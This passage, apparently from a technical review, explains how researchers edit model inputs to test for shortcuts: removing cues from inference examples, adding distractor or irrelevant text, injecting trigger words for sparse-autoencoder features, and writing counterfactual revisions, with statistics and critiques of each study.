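$$\text{OR} = \frac{P(y \mid b)\,/\,\left(1 - P(y \mid b)\right)}{P(y \mid \text{not } b)\,/\,\left(1 - P(y \mid \text{not } b)\right)}$$

An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The negation rule has an odds ratio of 2.86, because 53% of the examples with a listed word are contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of those without. A rule has to reach an odds ratio of 1.5 and statistical significance on 70% of the examples, then again on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten best rules, scoring them on odds ratio, how often examples with the label fit the rule, and how often examples that fit the rule have the label.

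The next step looks at examples where the cue is present but its usual label is wrong. With $c(x)$ for the correct label, the screen measures

$$r_{\text{present}} = P\left(f(x) = y \mid b(x) \text{ is true},\ c(x) \neq y\right)$$

and compares it with how often the model predicts $y$ when the cue is absent. If the model wrongly predicts "contradiction" more often when the hypothesis contains a negation, it may be relying on negation. This is still only a correlation, since such examples may resemble contradictions in other ways. All ten cues passed the screen for both models, including four that RoBERTa later failed to show any confirmed reliance on.

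GPT-4o then rewrites examples to remove the cue while keeping the relationship between the sentences. The Python rule checks that the cue is gone. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, labels the new pair without access to the original label. The software accepts the edit only if the two labels match. After a rejection, GPT-4o receives feedback and tries again.

Finally, a paired test compares the model's probability for the cue's label before and after each edit. For $n$ pairs,

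$$d_j = p(y \mid x'_j) - p(y \mid x_j), \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{s_d / \sqrt{n}}$$

where $\bar d$ is the mean of these differences, or the paired shift, and $s_d$ is their standard deviation. (The formula printed in *UNMASK* has the edited input in both terms, which would always give zero.) A cue counts as confirmed if the mean falls by more than 3 percentage points and the $p$-value is below 0.01.

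### A worked pair

One edited example is about temples in Nepal. In the premise, both Hindu and Buddhist temples can be pagodas, but "all" the stone towers of one kind are Hindu and "all" the white domed shrines are Buddhist. In the hypothesis, neither religion's temples can be pagodas, because "no one knows this construction style". The correct label is "contradiction".

GPT-4o deleted both uses of "all". It also changed the hypothesis so that the temples "cannot use the pagoda form" because the style "is unknown". The sentences still contradict each other, and four of the ten rules that were true before the edit are now false. If BERT's probability of "contradiction" fell from 0.95 to 0.85, the pair would contribute a difference of −0.10 to the test of each cue it was used for.

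However, the edit did not remove the negation. The negation rule lists "can't" but not "cannot", so the new hypothesis passes the check. The instructions to GPT-4o forbade replacing a listed word with an unlisted synonym, but neither automatic check enforces this. If BERT relies on negation in general, edits like this one will make its reliance look weaker than it is.

### Which cues the models relied on

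Ravuru and Srivastava confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa. For each model, they confirmed the same cues in all three training runs. In the table, "frequency" is the share of the label's examples that contain the cue. The shifts are averages over the three runs, apparently of BERT, since three of them are larger than the RoBERTa shifts reported in the text.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Frequency | Shift (points) | Pairs | Confirmed for |
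|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 88.5% | −15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.18 | 38.7% | −13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Shared words exceed 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.08 | 26.2% | −11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 9.1% | −11.1 | 93 | Both |
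| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 6.4% | −8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 31.6% | −7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Opposite absolutes, such as "all" and "none" | Contradiction | 8.05 | 1.6% | −10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 4.2% | −6.8 | 78 | BERT |
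| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 2.0% | −6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 1.0% | −7.4 | 27 | Neither |

The cues overlap heavily, so BERT's nine cues are closer to three shortcuts: word overlap, negation or absolute words, and length. A cue's odds ratio poorly predicts how much a model uses it. The largest shift came from a cue with a modest odds ratio, and the cue with the highest odds ratio was the only one not confirmed for either model.

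A model might, for several reasons, not use a cue that predicts the label. Training changes a model mainly where it makes mistakes, so a cue adds little if the model can already get those examples right from their meaning. RoBERTa's more thorough pretraining may have helped it do this. A cue may also be too rare to learn, or it may predict the label only because it contains a broader cue. For example, whenever the last rule in the table is true, so is the general negation rule.

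But the evidence that neither model uses this last cue is weak. Its odds ratio of 10.01 appears to come from just six examples in the held-out 30%, five of them contradictions. Its average shift of −7.4 points is larger than the shifts for two cues that passed the test for BERT. It failed because the test had only 27 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 9 points either way. Ravuru and Srivastava calculate a 34% chance of detecting an effect of this size with so few pairs. That figure matches a significance threshold of 0.05, but they used 0.01, which would lower the chance to about 15%.

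The differences between BERT and RoBERTa need similar caution. Ravuru and Srivastava call RoBERTa "immune" to three cues that BERT uses. The evidence for immunity is strongest for the cue that combines "there", "was", "is" or "are" with "no" or "none", where RoBERTa's $t$ was −0.11 on 78 pairs. For the other two, $t$ was −1.67 and −1.38, so a small effect is possible. A significant result for one model and a non-significant one for the other does not establish that the models differ. Both models received the same edited pairs, so the researchers could have tested the difference between the models' shifts directly.

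HANS separately tests whether word overlap is enough to produce a wrong answer. When the hypothesis reused the premise's words but did not follow from it, BERT was right only 9.5% of the time and RoBERTa 80.5%. RoBERTa's accuracy fell to 30.2% when the reused words formed an unbroken stretch of the premise. UNMASK mostly tests whether a model needs the overlap when it points to the right answer. RoBERTa's confidence can therefore depend on shared words even if they do not usually decide its answer.

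### Why no sentiment words passed

Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to BERT on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and the longer IMDB. The cues were words such as "excellent" and "awful". Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test, and none passed. The average shifts were −0.26 points on SST-2 and −0.67 points on IMDB.

The researchers had expected this because sentiment words are what the task measures, not a shortcut. That doesn't fully explain the result, because insults are also much of what makes a comment toxic, yet removing derogatory words from a set of online comments lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 66.8 points. A better explanation may be that when GPT-4o removes "excellent" but has to keep the review positive, it praises the film in other words that BERT also recognises. BERT does not need these particular words, but the result does not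 mean that it ignores sentiment words. When the researchers erased the corresponding features from BERT's internal representation, accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The sentiment experiments used only one model and one training run.

### What else could cause the shifts

UNMASK did not use a matched control edit, which would reword the same examples to a similar extent but leave the cue in place.

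Rewriting alone could have a considerable effect. The edited examples came from the models' training data, so BERT had probably been trained on each original several times with its correct label, but never on the edited version. The researchers also chose examples where the cue's label was correct. BERT would already give that label a high probability in most of them, so a disturbance could lower it much more easily than raise it. All ten shifts are negative, and five are between −6.7 and −8.6 points. If rewriting alone produced a shift of −7 points, most of the evidence for those five would disappear, while the overlap and length cues would still show an effect.

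Some results suggest that rewriting alone does not always do this. The edits to film reviews had almost no effect on BERT, and one set of MNLI edits had almost no effect on RoBERTa, but neither result is a control for BERT on MNLI.

Another possible cause is that some edits changed the correct label. A human reviewer checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and judged that 45 had clearly kept the label. The other five were borderline, such as a change from "never" to "rarely" that turned a contradiction into something closer to neutral. A good classifier should become less confident after such an edit. If a tenth of the pairs had edits like this, and each lowered the probability by 50 points, the average shift would be −5 points without any shortcut. Because the sample had just 50 edits, the true share of such edits could be from about 3% to 22%.

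Using one language model to write the edits and an unrelated one to judge them makes it less likely that both make the same mistake. Hiding the original label from the judge also helps. The judge can still be wrong. Qwen3-32B agreed with the majority of human raters on 80.3% of a set of examples chosen because people disagree about them. *Truth or Twist?* (2025) tested language models on whether an edit had changed the correct label, and even the best judge's results differed from human raters' by 22.78% on average.

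The accepted edits may also be a biased sample. An edit passes only if Qwen3-32B can still identify the original relationship, which favours examples whose meaning is clear without the cue. Those examples may also be easier for BERT, so its shift on the rejected edits could have been larger. This bias would make BERT's reliance on the cue look smaller than it is, whereas the missing control could make it look larger, and there is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel.

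When several cues occur together, GPT-4o tries to remove them all, as it did in the temple example. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore treat each shift as an upper limit on that cue's own contribution. This limit is reasonable if the other cues push towards the same label, but cues for different labels could partly cancel out. On the toxicity task they also tried removing one cue at a time. Removing interjections together with other cues had lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24.3 points, but removing them alone had no significant effect ($p = 0.068$).

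### Meaning-preserving, random and searched substitutions

UNMASK's edits are meant to preserve meaning. GPT-4o has no access to the classifier's output, so it cannot select wordings for the large shifts they produce. Other studies replace words at random, which measures general sensitivity to damaged input, or search for the replacements that degrade the model's performance most, which measures something close to the worst case.

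Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared random substitutions with substitutions chosen by search at the same positions. They used 300 Wikipedia passages and six language models, four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5. These models predict text instead of classifying it, so the researchers measured how improbable each passage was under the model, using negative log-likelihood. This is the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens, where $p$ is the model's probability for each token given the ones before it.

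The searched edits used HotFlip, a method from 2018. At each randomly chosen position, HotFlip estimates how much every possible replacement $t$ would raise this loss $L$:

$$L(t) - L(x_i) \approx (e_t - e_{x_i}) \cdot \nabla_{e_{x_i}} L$$

Here $e_t$ and $e_{x_i}$ are the lists of numbers the model uses to represent the new and old tokens, and the gradient $\nabla_{e_{x_i}} L$ describes how the loss responds to small changes in the old token's numbers. The researchers then tried the 50 most promising tokens and kept the one that raised the loss most, if any did. For the control, they put a random token at every position that HotFlip had changed.

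The table gives results for the smallest GPT-2 at a 30% edit rate. The synonym result comes from a separate experiment that replaced words instead of tokens, so its positions do not match those of the other results.

| Substitution | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 1 in 50 |
| Synonyms | 5.43 | 1 in 230 |
| Random tokens | 8.52 | 1 in 5,000 |
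| HotFlip | 11.03 | 1 in 62,000 |

HotFlip did more damage than random tokens in all six models, at edit rates of 5% and 30%. But random tokens had about 65% of HotFlip's effect on this GPT-2, so most of the increase in loss would have occurred without any search. HotFlip's extra damage came mainly from trying many candidates. When the researchers tried only the most promising token, the loss was 8.91, not far above the random result.

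Part of the increase is also unavoidable, because a token that does not belong in a sentence should be improbable. How much the edits changed the text the model wrote next is a better sign of wider disruption. On a scale from 0 to 1, this difference was 0.64 for HotFlip and 0.57 for random tokens, a much smaller gap.

Searching for any word substitution that changes a model's output cannot replace testing a specific cue, because the search can succeed on almost any model without showing what the model normally relies on. Limiting the search to synonyms does not guarantee that the meaning is preserved. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), people generally disagreed that the words chosen by several synonym-based attacks preserved the meaning.

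### Checking explanations by running the edit

The same approach can test explanations of how chatbots behave. In *Would this change your answer?*, a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) used edits to find out why language models responded in unexpected ways to real users' prompts. Because the responses were free text, another model answered a fixed yes/no question about each one, such as whether it contained a particular error. The study then compared the share of "yes" answers before and after an edit.

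In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named "max" and "min". The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so the inputs 10 and 2 give results from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers' system renamed the inputs "a" and "b", which did not change what the code does.

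Other renamings served as a control. The error also occurred with "upper" and "lower", which suggest a range, but not with "multiplier" and "offset", so the renaming itself did not make the difference. UNMASK lacks this kind of comparison.

A Claude model, an Anthropic language model, chose 5 to 15 edits for each behaviour and saw the results as it went, so the process was partly a search for large effects. As a safeguard, another agent repeated each edit from a description, and the researchers dropped about one in ten edits because the result did not reproduce. They dropped a similar share because the edit had changed more than one thing.

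They then turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. A claim counted as true if the behaviour's rate moved by at least 50 points and false if it moved by at most 15; they left out results in between. The false claims were plausible because the investigating model had selected each edit as worth trying. The final set for Gemma contained 1,294 claims.

These results were difficult to predict without running the edits. Claude Opus 4.8 read the original prompt and response and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. It was right on about three quarters of the claims, with an AUC of 0.814. Tools that read Gemma's internal activity did not improve its predictions, and its AUC with them was between 0.808 and 0.812. The descriptions these tools produced usually included both the suspected cause and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one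 caused the other.

For the same reason, the researchers scored only the measured effects of edits and did not assume that the investigating model's written explanations were correct. Karvonen and colleagues recommend checking causal claims by intervention where possible, but warn that it is often hard to design an edit that isolates the suspected cause.

Sampling fewer responses also makes large chance differences more likely. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) used the same method on a newer model, Qwen3.6-27B, but with 10 responses per prompt instead of 30. If a behaviour occurs half the time and an edit has no effect on it, chance will produce a change of at least 50 percentage points in about 4% of comparisons with 10 responses, and in about 0.01% with 30.

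## Adding tokens: irrelevant sentences and suspected trigger words

Researchers also add tokens to an input without removing any. They add irrelevant material to an ordinary input to test whether the model ignores it. They also add a suspected trigger to an input that lacks the property the model is meant to detect, to test whether the trigger is enough to produce a particular output.

### Distractor sentences in reading comprehension

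Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added irrelevant sentences to the Wikipedia paragraphs in SQuAD, a question-answering dataset. Each answer is a span of the paragraph, and a typical model picks the answer's first and last tokens, so its labels are positions in the text.

In one paragraph, John Elway wins Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. A leading model of the time correctly named him when asked which quarterback was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang then added a final sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean, who wore number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and the model changed its answer to "Jeff Dean".

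Jia and Liang's software wrote such sentences by replacing key words in the question with antonyms or similar names and numbers, then turning the result into a statement with a fake answer. Crowd workers corrected the grammar and discarded sentences that conflicted with the correct answer. Jia and Liang either added one of the approved sentences at random or tried up to five on the model and kept the most damaging. They also searched for the most damaging ten-word strings, whether or not they made sense.

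The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which measure the word overlap between the given answer and the correct one. The search was slow and needed the models' probabilities, so it was run on only four models.

| Addition | Sixteen models | Four of these models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4 | 75.7 | 92.6 |
| Random approved sentence | 46.6 | 43.4 | 89.2 |
| Most damaging approved sentence | 36.4 | 31.3 | 79.5 |
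| Searched string of common words | | 46.1 | |
| Searched string, also using words from the question | | 6.7 | |

Adding a random sentence lowered scores by 29 points, compared with 39 for the most damaging sentence, so most of the effect did not depend on tailoring the sentence to the model. People lost only 3.4 points with a random sentence, which suggests that the correct answer usually remained clear. Their larger loss in the next row is mostly ordinary error, because someone who sees up to five versions of a question is likely to get one of them wrong.

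The extra length alone probably doesn't explain the models' errors. When the four models went from right to wrong, 96.6% of their new answers came from the added sentence. If length were the cause, many would have come from elsewhere in the paragraph. The models were apparently matching words in the question to words in the text.

Strings found by searching against one model are weaker evidence about models in general. One search found strings that cut the targeted model's score to 7.6, but the other three models still scored between 54 and 61 with the same strings.

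Jia and Liang then retrained one model on paragraphs with distractors at the end, which raised its score on the most damaging sentences from 34.8 to 70.4. But when they moved the distractors to the beginning and used new fake answers, the retrained model scored only 39.2. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence or the familiar fake answers, but the test changed both at once, so it cannot show which. *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training* (2018) describes a training method that varies both the position and the fake answers, so that a model cannot succeed by ignoring a fixed position or familiar answers.

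### Irrelevant text and current language models

Zhang and colleagues found that made-up words changed gpt-4.1's individual answers but not its average accuracy, and this pattern largely persists in newer models. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of each question. The table gives MMLU-Pro results for four models answering without step-by-step reasoning. The last two columns describe changes in the chance of a right answer, in percentage points, after subtracting estimated sampling noise.

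| Model | Accuracy without added text | Change in accuracy | Average change per question, up or down | Average fall on the worst-affected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.5 | 80.2% | +0.3 | 2.4 | 10.0 |
| gpt-5.4 | 81.2% | −2.1 | 4.6 | 26.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.0% | +0.2 | 4.8 | 15.9 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 74.9% | −3.6 | 8.3 | 47.3 |

The affected questions differed from model to model, with an average correlation of 0.00 between models. They also depended on how many tokens were added. For gpt-5.4, the effects of adding 10 and 100 tokens correlated at 0.59, but those of adding 10 and 10,000 tokens correlated at only 0.08.

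When Zhang and colleagues asked gpt-4.1 to reason step by step before answering, the average change per question fell from 4.3 points to 1.3, and the drop on the worst-affected tenth of questions shrank from 19.7 points to 6.4. More reasoning also made gpt-5.4 steadier but did not remove the problem.

Meaningful additions can do much more harm. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added three kinds of text to eleven sets of tasks: random documents, unrelated chat histories, and distractors that a language model wrote to resemble the question. Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 77.8 without additions, 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with chat histories and 48.0 with distractors.

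These are harmonic means, which give extra weight to the lowest scores. The written distractors lowered the ordinary average from 80.2 to 57.0. The score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on one set of questions that require combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. A distractor that resembles the question can also make the correct answer less clear, so a human baseline like Jia and Liang's is especially useful for this kind of addition.

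Both teams tested the open model gpt-oss-120b on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Zhang and colleagues found that made-up words lowered its accuracy by 2.1 points. Lee and colleagues found that a random document lowered it by 2.9 points, a written distractor by 5.0 and an unrelated chat history by 12.3. The two experiments used different settings, so the 2.1-point drop is only roughly comparable with the others.

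Irrelevant text can also push answers in a consistent direction. *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026) reports that models that answer questions about images usually answered "yes" less often when text unrelated to the image was added. The effect was generally larger when the prompt suggested that the text might be relevant. The paired shift for "yes" would show the direction of this change, which a flip rate would miss.

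Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) give an example of how much the content of added text matters in *The Intrusion Pathway*. They put different texts before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the model's raw score for "Berlin", before its conversion into a probability.

| Added text | Change in score for "Berlin" |
|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | +4.8 |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | +1.8 |
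| "Calculator." | −0.2 |
| "Computers are useful." | −1.1 |
| A longer sentence about computers | −2.3 |
| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | −2.6 |

The longer sentence about computers lowered the score almost as much as the false statement about Munich. The sentence about France contains no information about Germany, but it raised the score, probably because it shows what kind of answer to give. A researcher who used it as a neutral control would therefore underestimate how much other additions help and overestimate how much they hurt.

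### Separating length and position from content

Any insertion makes the input longer and moves some of the original tokens. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) argue that length by itself lowers performance. They inserted up to 30,000 irrelevant tokens between the facts of a problem and the question. At the longest length, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 problems exactly, but its accuracy was 24.2% lower. Accuracy also fell when the added tokens were blank spaces, and when an attention mask prevented the model from attending to them.

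Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes this for tasks where a model only has to find a fact. Liu hid a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. The total length and the position of the statement stayed the same while the surrounding text changed. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, the results at 32,000 tokens were as follows:

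| Surrounding text | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neutral (numbers, random words or a repeated sentence) | 96–99% |
| The same neutral text, masked | 48–54% |

Masking the neutral text did far more harm than leaving it visible. Du and colleagues used the mask to isolate the effect of length, but the masked tokens still count towards each word's position, which leaves long gaps unlike anything in the model's training.

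Liu also filled the space with statements about other codes, and accuracy fell to between 11% and 21% at lengths from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. Liu describes this as competition for the model's attention, but many of these statements gave a different code for the same word, about 50 on average at 32,000 tokens. Nothing in the text marked one code as correct, so the model could hardly be expected to choose the intended one, and the edit did not preserve the label. Contradiction mattered much more than similar wording, since all five of Liu's models were right at least 97% of the time in texts of up to 2,048 tokens with no contradictory code.

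Blank space is not a safe neutral filler either. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without additions, 57.5% when neutral text brought the input to 4,096 tokens, and 36.0% when blank space was used instead. The effect varies between models. In Du and colleagues' test, 30,000 tokens of blank space lowered accuracy on the same exam by 1.0 point for GPT-4o and 67.6 points for Claude 3.5. Researchers should therefore try several fillers before attributing a change to length.

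A researcher can check for effects of position by putting the same addition in several places. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) describes such an experiment, with filler that lengthened each item from 136 to 326 tokens. Neither the extra length nor the filler's position made much difference. However, a marker labelled the filler as irrelevant, which probably made it easier for the model to ignore.

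### Injecting words into text without reasoning

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested for trigger words by adding tokens. A language model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild this list from a few of its thousands of components, called features. Each feature has an activation at each token, which is high when the feature is strongly present.

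Some researchers identify "reasoning features" by looking for features that activate more strongly on step-by-step reasoning than on other text. But words such as "wait" and "let" are also more common in reasoning text, so a feature that only detects one of these words would pass the same test.

Ma and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such detectors. In a simplified model, the autoencoder represents an activation $h$ by choosing feature strengths $z$ that minimise

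$$\lVert h - Wz \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where the columns of $W$ are the directions of the features. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second penalises using many features. If the directions are perpendicular and have length 1, the best solution moves every strength towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any strength smaller than that becomes zero.

Suppose a recurring word has a strength of 1, and the rest of the reasoning, which varies, is spread at random over 100 directions with strengths of around 0.1. With $\lambda/2 = 0.2$, the word keeps a strength of 0.8, while only about 1% of the total squared strength of the rest remains. The calculation assumes that reasoning is spread out this way, so it shows how the problem could arise but not how common it is.

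For the main experiment, Ma and colleagues used seven layers across three language models and two collections of reasoning text. For each of the 14 combinations of layer and collection, they selected the 100 features that best separated reasoning from ordinary web text. They then found the words and short phrases in the reasoning text that activated each feature most strongly on average, and inserted a few of them into 64-token pieces of web text. They tried eight methods, such as putting three tokens at the beginning, spreading them through the text or using them to replace random words.

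A feature's score for a text was its highest activation at any token. To compare the edited and unedited texts, Ma and colleagues used Cohen's $d$, the difference between the average scores divided by their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar a_{\text{injected}} - \bar a_{\text{baseline}}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}$$

If scores follow a bell curve, the average edited text scores higher than 79% of unedited texts when $d$ is 0.8, and higher than 58% when $d$ is 0.2. Ma and colleagues classified each feature by the method that produced the largest effect. The shares below combine all 1,400 results.

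| Class | Effect of injected tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | $d$ of at least 0.8 | 44% |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12% |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 18% |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not statistically significant | 26% |

Between 45% and 90% of the features in each combination responded at least weakly. In two older models from Google's Gemma-2 family, the range was 43% to 56%, and at most 8% of features were token-driven.

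A response in this sense can be much weaker than the response to reasoning text. Ma and colleagues report that, in one layer of Gemma-3-12B, injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 for reasoning text. A few features with very high activations probably dominate the mean.

### What a response to injected tokens establishes

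If adding "wait" to a recipe makes a detector fire, the word is enough to set it off. The detector may still use context, as comparing the activations of two hypothetical detectors shows.

| Text | Word detector | Mixed detector |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0 | 0 |
| Ordinary text with "wait" added | 8 | 8 |
| Reasoning that contains "wait" | 8 | 20 |
| The same reasoning without "wait" | 0 | 12 |

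Token injection compares only the top two rows, where the detectors respond identically. To tell them apart, a researcher has to keep the word and change its context, or remove the word from real reasoning. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a feature might respond to both a word and some aspect of reasoning. Their injection results are good evidence that many of these features do not detect reasoning alone, but they do not establish that the features detect only words.

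A comparison with the unedited text also cannot separate the effect of these particular tokens from the effect of adding any tokens. Three extra tokens give a feature three more chances to reach a high activation, disrupt the grammar, and shift the position of the original text. A matched control would insert the same number of neutral tokens in the same place.

Repeating that comparison at the beginning, middle and end of the text would show whether the effect depends on position. Position may matter, because adding tokens at the beginning had the largest effect for 69.7% of features in the one combination that Ma and colleagues examined. They take this to mean that the presence of the tokens is usually enough to produce the effect. But language models often process the first tokens of a text unusually, whatever those tokens are. To control for broken grammar, a researcher could compare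 the effects of adding two equally fluent sentences, only one of which contains the suspected word.

Inserting neutral tokens would probably not produce the largest effects, because each feature received the tokens that had activated it most strongly. The 18% of results in the weak class are more doubtful, because a small general disturbance from the insertion could produce a $d$ of 0.2. Chance is unlikely to explain them, even though Ma and colleagues kept the best of eight methods. With 500 edited and 500 unedited texts, a feature that did not respond would reach a $d$ of 0.2 under at least one method less than 1% of the time.

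### Counterexamples for the remaining features

The context-dependent features had passed the injection test, so Ma and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a Google language model, look for counterexamples to 248 of them. For each feature, Gemini proposed a pattern the feature might be detecting, then wrote text that contained the pattern but no reasoning. It was also instructed to paraphrase reasoning that had strongly activated the feature while keeping the meaning. Text without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the reasoning examples. A paraphrase counted if it produced less than a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, stopped early if it found three counterexamples of each kind, and then gave a final verdict.

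It classified none of the 248 as genuine reasoning features. One fired on advice that tourists "first need to" cross a jungle path to reach a temple, so it seemed to detect a way of describing steps. Another fired on a first-person solution to a subtraction problem about stickers, but not on a paraphrase that explained the same subtraction impersonally.

How to interpret some of these examples depends on what counts as reasoning. Working out the steps to reach a temple is arguably a simple form of it, and an impersonal explanation may leave out some of the deliberation in the original. Gemini both wrote the texts and gave the verdict, so a separate judge, like the one in UNMASK, would have made the result more convincing.

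The test is also very strict. As with searched word substitutions, a search guided by the feature's own activations can find a few failures in a detector that is usually right. Running the same procedure on features with a well-established meaning, such as detectors for a particular language, would show whether any feature can pass. Even if none of the 248 features detects reasoning, Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that the model represents reasoning across many features.

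## Changing a few words so that the correct label changes

Researchers also make small edits that change the correct label, because label-preserving edits can't expose a classifier that misses changes in meaning. Most of the wording stays the same, including any shortcut, so a classifier that relies on the shortcut will tend to keep its old prediction, which is now wrong.

### Revising film reviews and inference pairs

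Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise IMDB film reviews so that the opposite label became correct. The revised reviews had to be coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film to "one of the wildest ever scenes" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. Another changed a statement that the world of Atlantis was fantastic to say that it "is supposed to be fantastic". The final dataset had 1,707 reviews for training, 245 for tuning and 488 for testing, each with one revision.

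The table compares BERT with a support vector machine (SVM), a much simpler classifier that adds up a weight for every word. The figures are percentages of test reviews classified correctly.

| Training reviews | SVM, originals | SVM, revisions | BERT, originals | BERT, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revisions | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
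| Both (3,400) | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 originals | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 originals | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |

The SVM trained on originals did no better than guessing on the revisions, and eleven times as much data raised its score there by only 10 points. Compared with training on the same number of reviews, all originals, training on both kinds lowered its score on originals by 1.4 points but raised its score on revisions by 33.

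The word weights help explain this. The SVM trained on the original reviews had learned to associate "horror" with negative reviews and "romantic" with positive ones. Workers had no reason to change these words, so in the combined data a review containing "horror" appears once as negative and once as positive, and the word no longer predicts the label.

The fall from 80% to 51% may not be due entirely to shortcuts, because the revisions also differ from ordinary reviews in style. BERT could tell originals from revisions 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviews from other sources are a fairer test of whether including revisions in the training data helped. BERT trained on both originals and revisions scored 85.1% on Amazon reviews and 89.4% on Yelp reviews, while BERT trained on 3,400 originals scored 80.0% and 85.3%. Across five classifiers and three outside sources, the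 combined data gave the better result in 14 of 15 comparisons.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same for natural language inference, using pairs from SNLI. Workers revised either the premise or the hypothesis to fit each of the two other labels. For example, with a premise about students in a lecture hall, changing the hypothesis from "Students are indoors" to "Students are on the soccer field" turned entailment into contradiction. This produced 6,664 revised pairs for training and 1,600 for testing.

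BERT trained on about 500,000 SNLI pairs correctly classified 90.4% of the original test pairs but only 54.3% of those with a revised premise. BERT trained instead on 8,300 pairs that included revisions scored higher on the revised-premise pairs, at 64.6%, but lower on the originals, at 73.5%.

Revising the premise is an especially strict test for a classifier that relies on the hypothesis alone, because the correct label changes while the hypothesis stays the same. A network given only the hypotheses correctly labeled 69.0% of the original pairs but 15.4% of the pairs with a revised premise. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.6%.

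We can predict this result from the network's accuracy on the original pairs. If the network labels the original pair correctly, it repeats that label for both revisions and is wrong both times. If it labels the original incorrectly, it repeats one of the other two labels, which is correct for exactly one revision. Its expected accuracy on the revisions is therefore $(1 - 0.690)/2$, or 15.5%.

### Contrast sets and the consistency score

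Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend that a data set's creators edit its test examples themselves, because they know best what the data set should measure. A contrast set is a group of slightly altered versions of one test example, usually with a different correct label. In one example, a model classifies a sentence about two photographs as true or false. The original sentence is a true description of two similarly coloured chow dogs face to face in one image. Changing "chow dogs" to "cats", "two" to "three" or "similarly" to "differently" makes the sentence false.

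The researchers wrote contrast sets for ten data sets. They did not look at any model's output while editing, so that the edits would not target one model's weaknesses. For most data sets, an edit took one to three minutes.

Their main score is consistency, the share of contrast sets on which a model gets everything right, including the original. With $S_1, \dots, S_M$ for the sets and $c(x)$ for the correct label of $x$,

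$$\text{consistency} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[f(x) = c(x) \text{ for every } x \in S_m\right]$$

The table gives results for six of the data sets. The first two columns show each data set's usual score, which is accuracy for most and a measure of overlap with the correct answer for Quoref and DROP.

| Task | Model, originals | Model, edits | Consistency | People, originals | People, edits |
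|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
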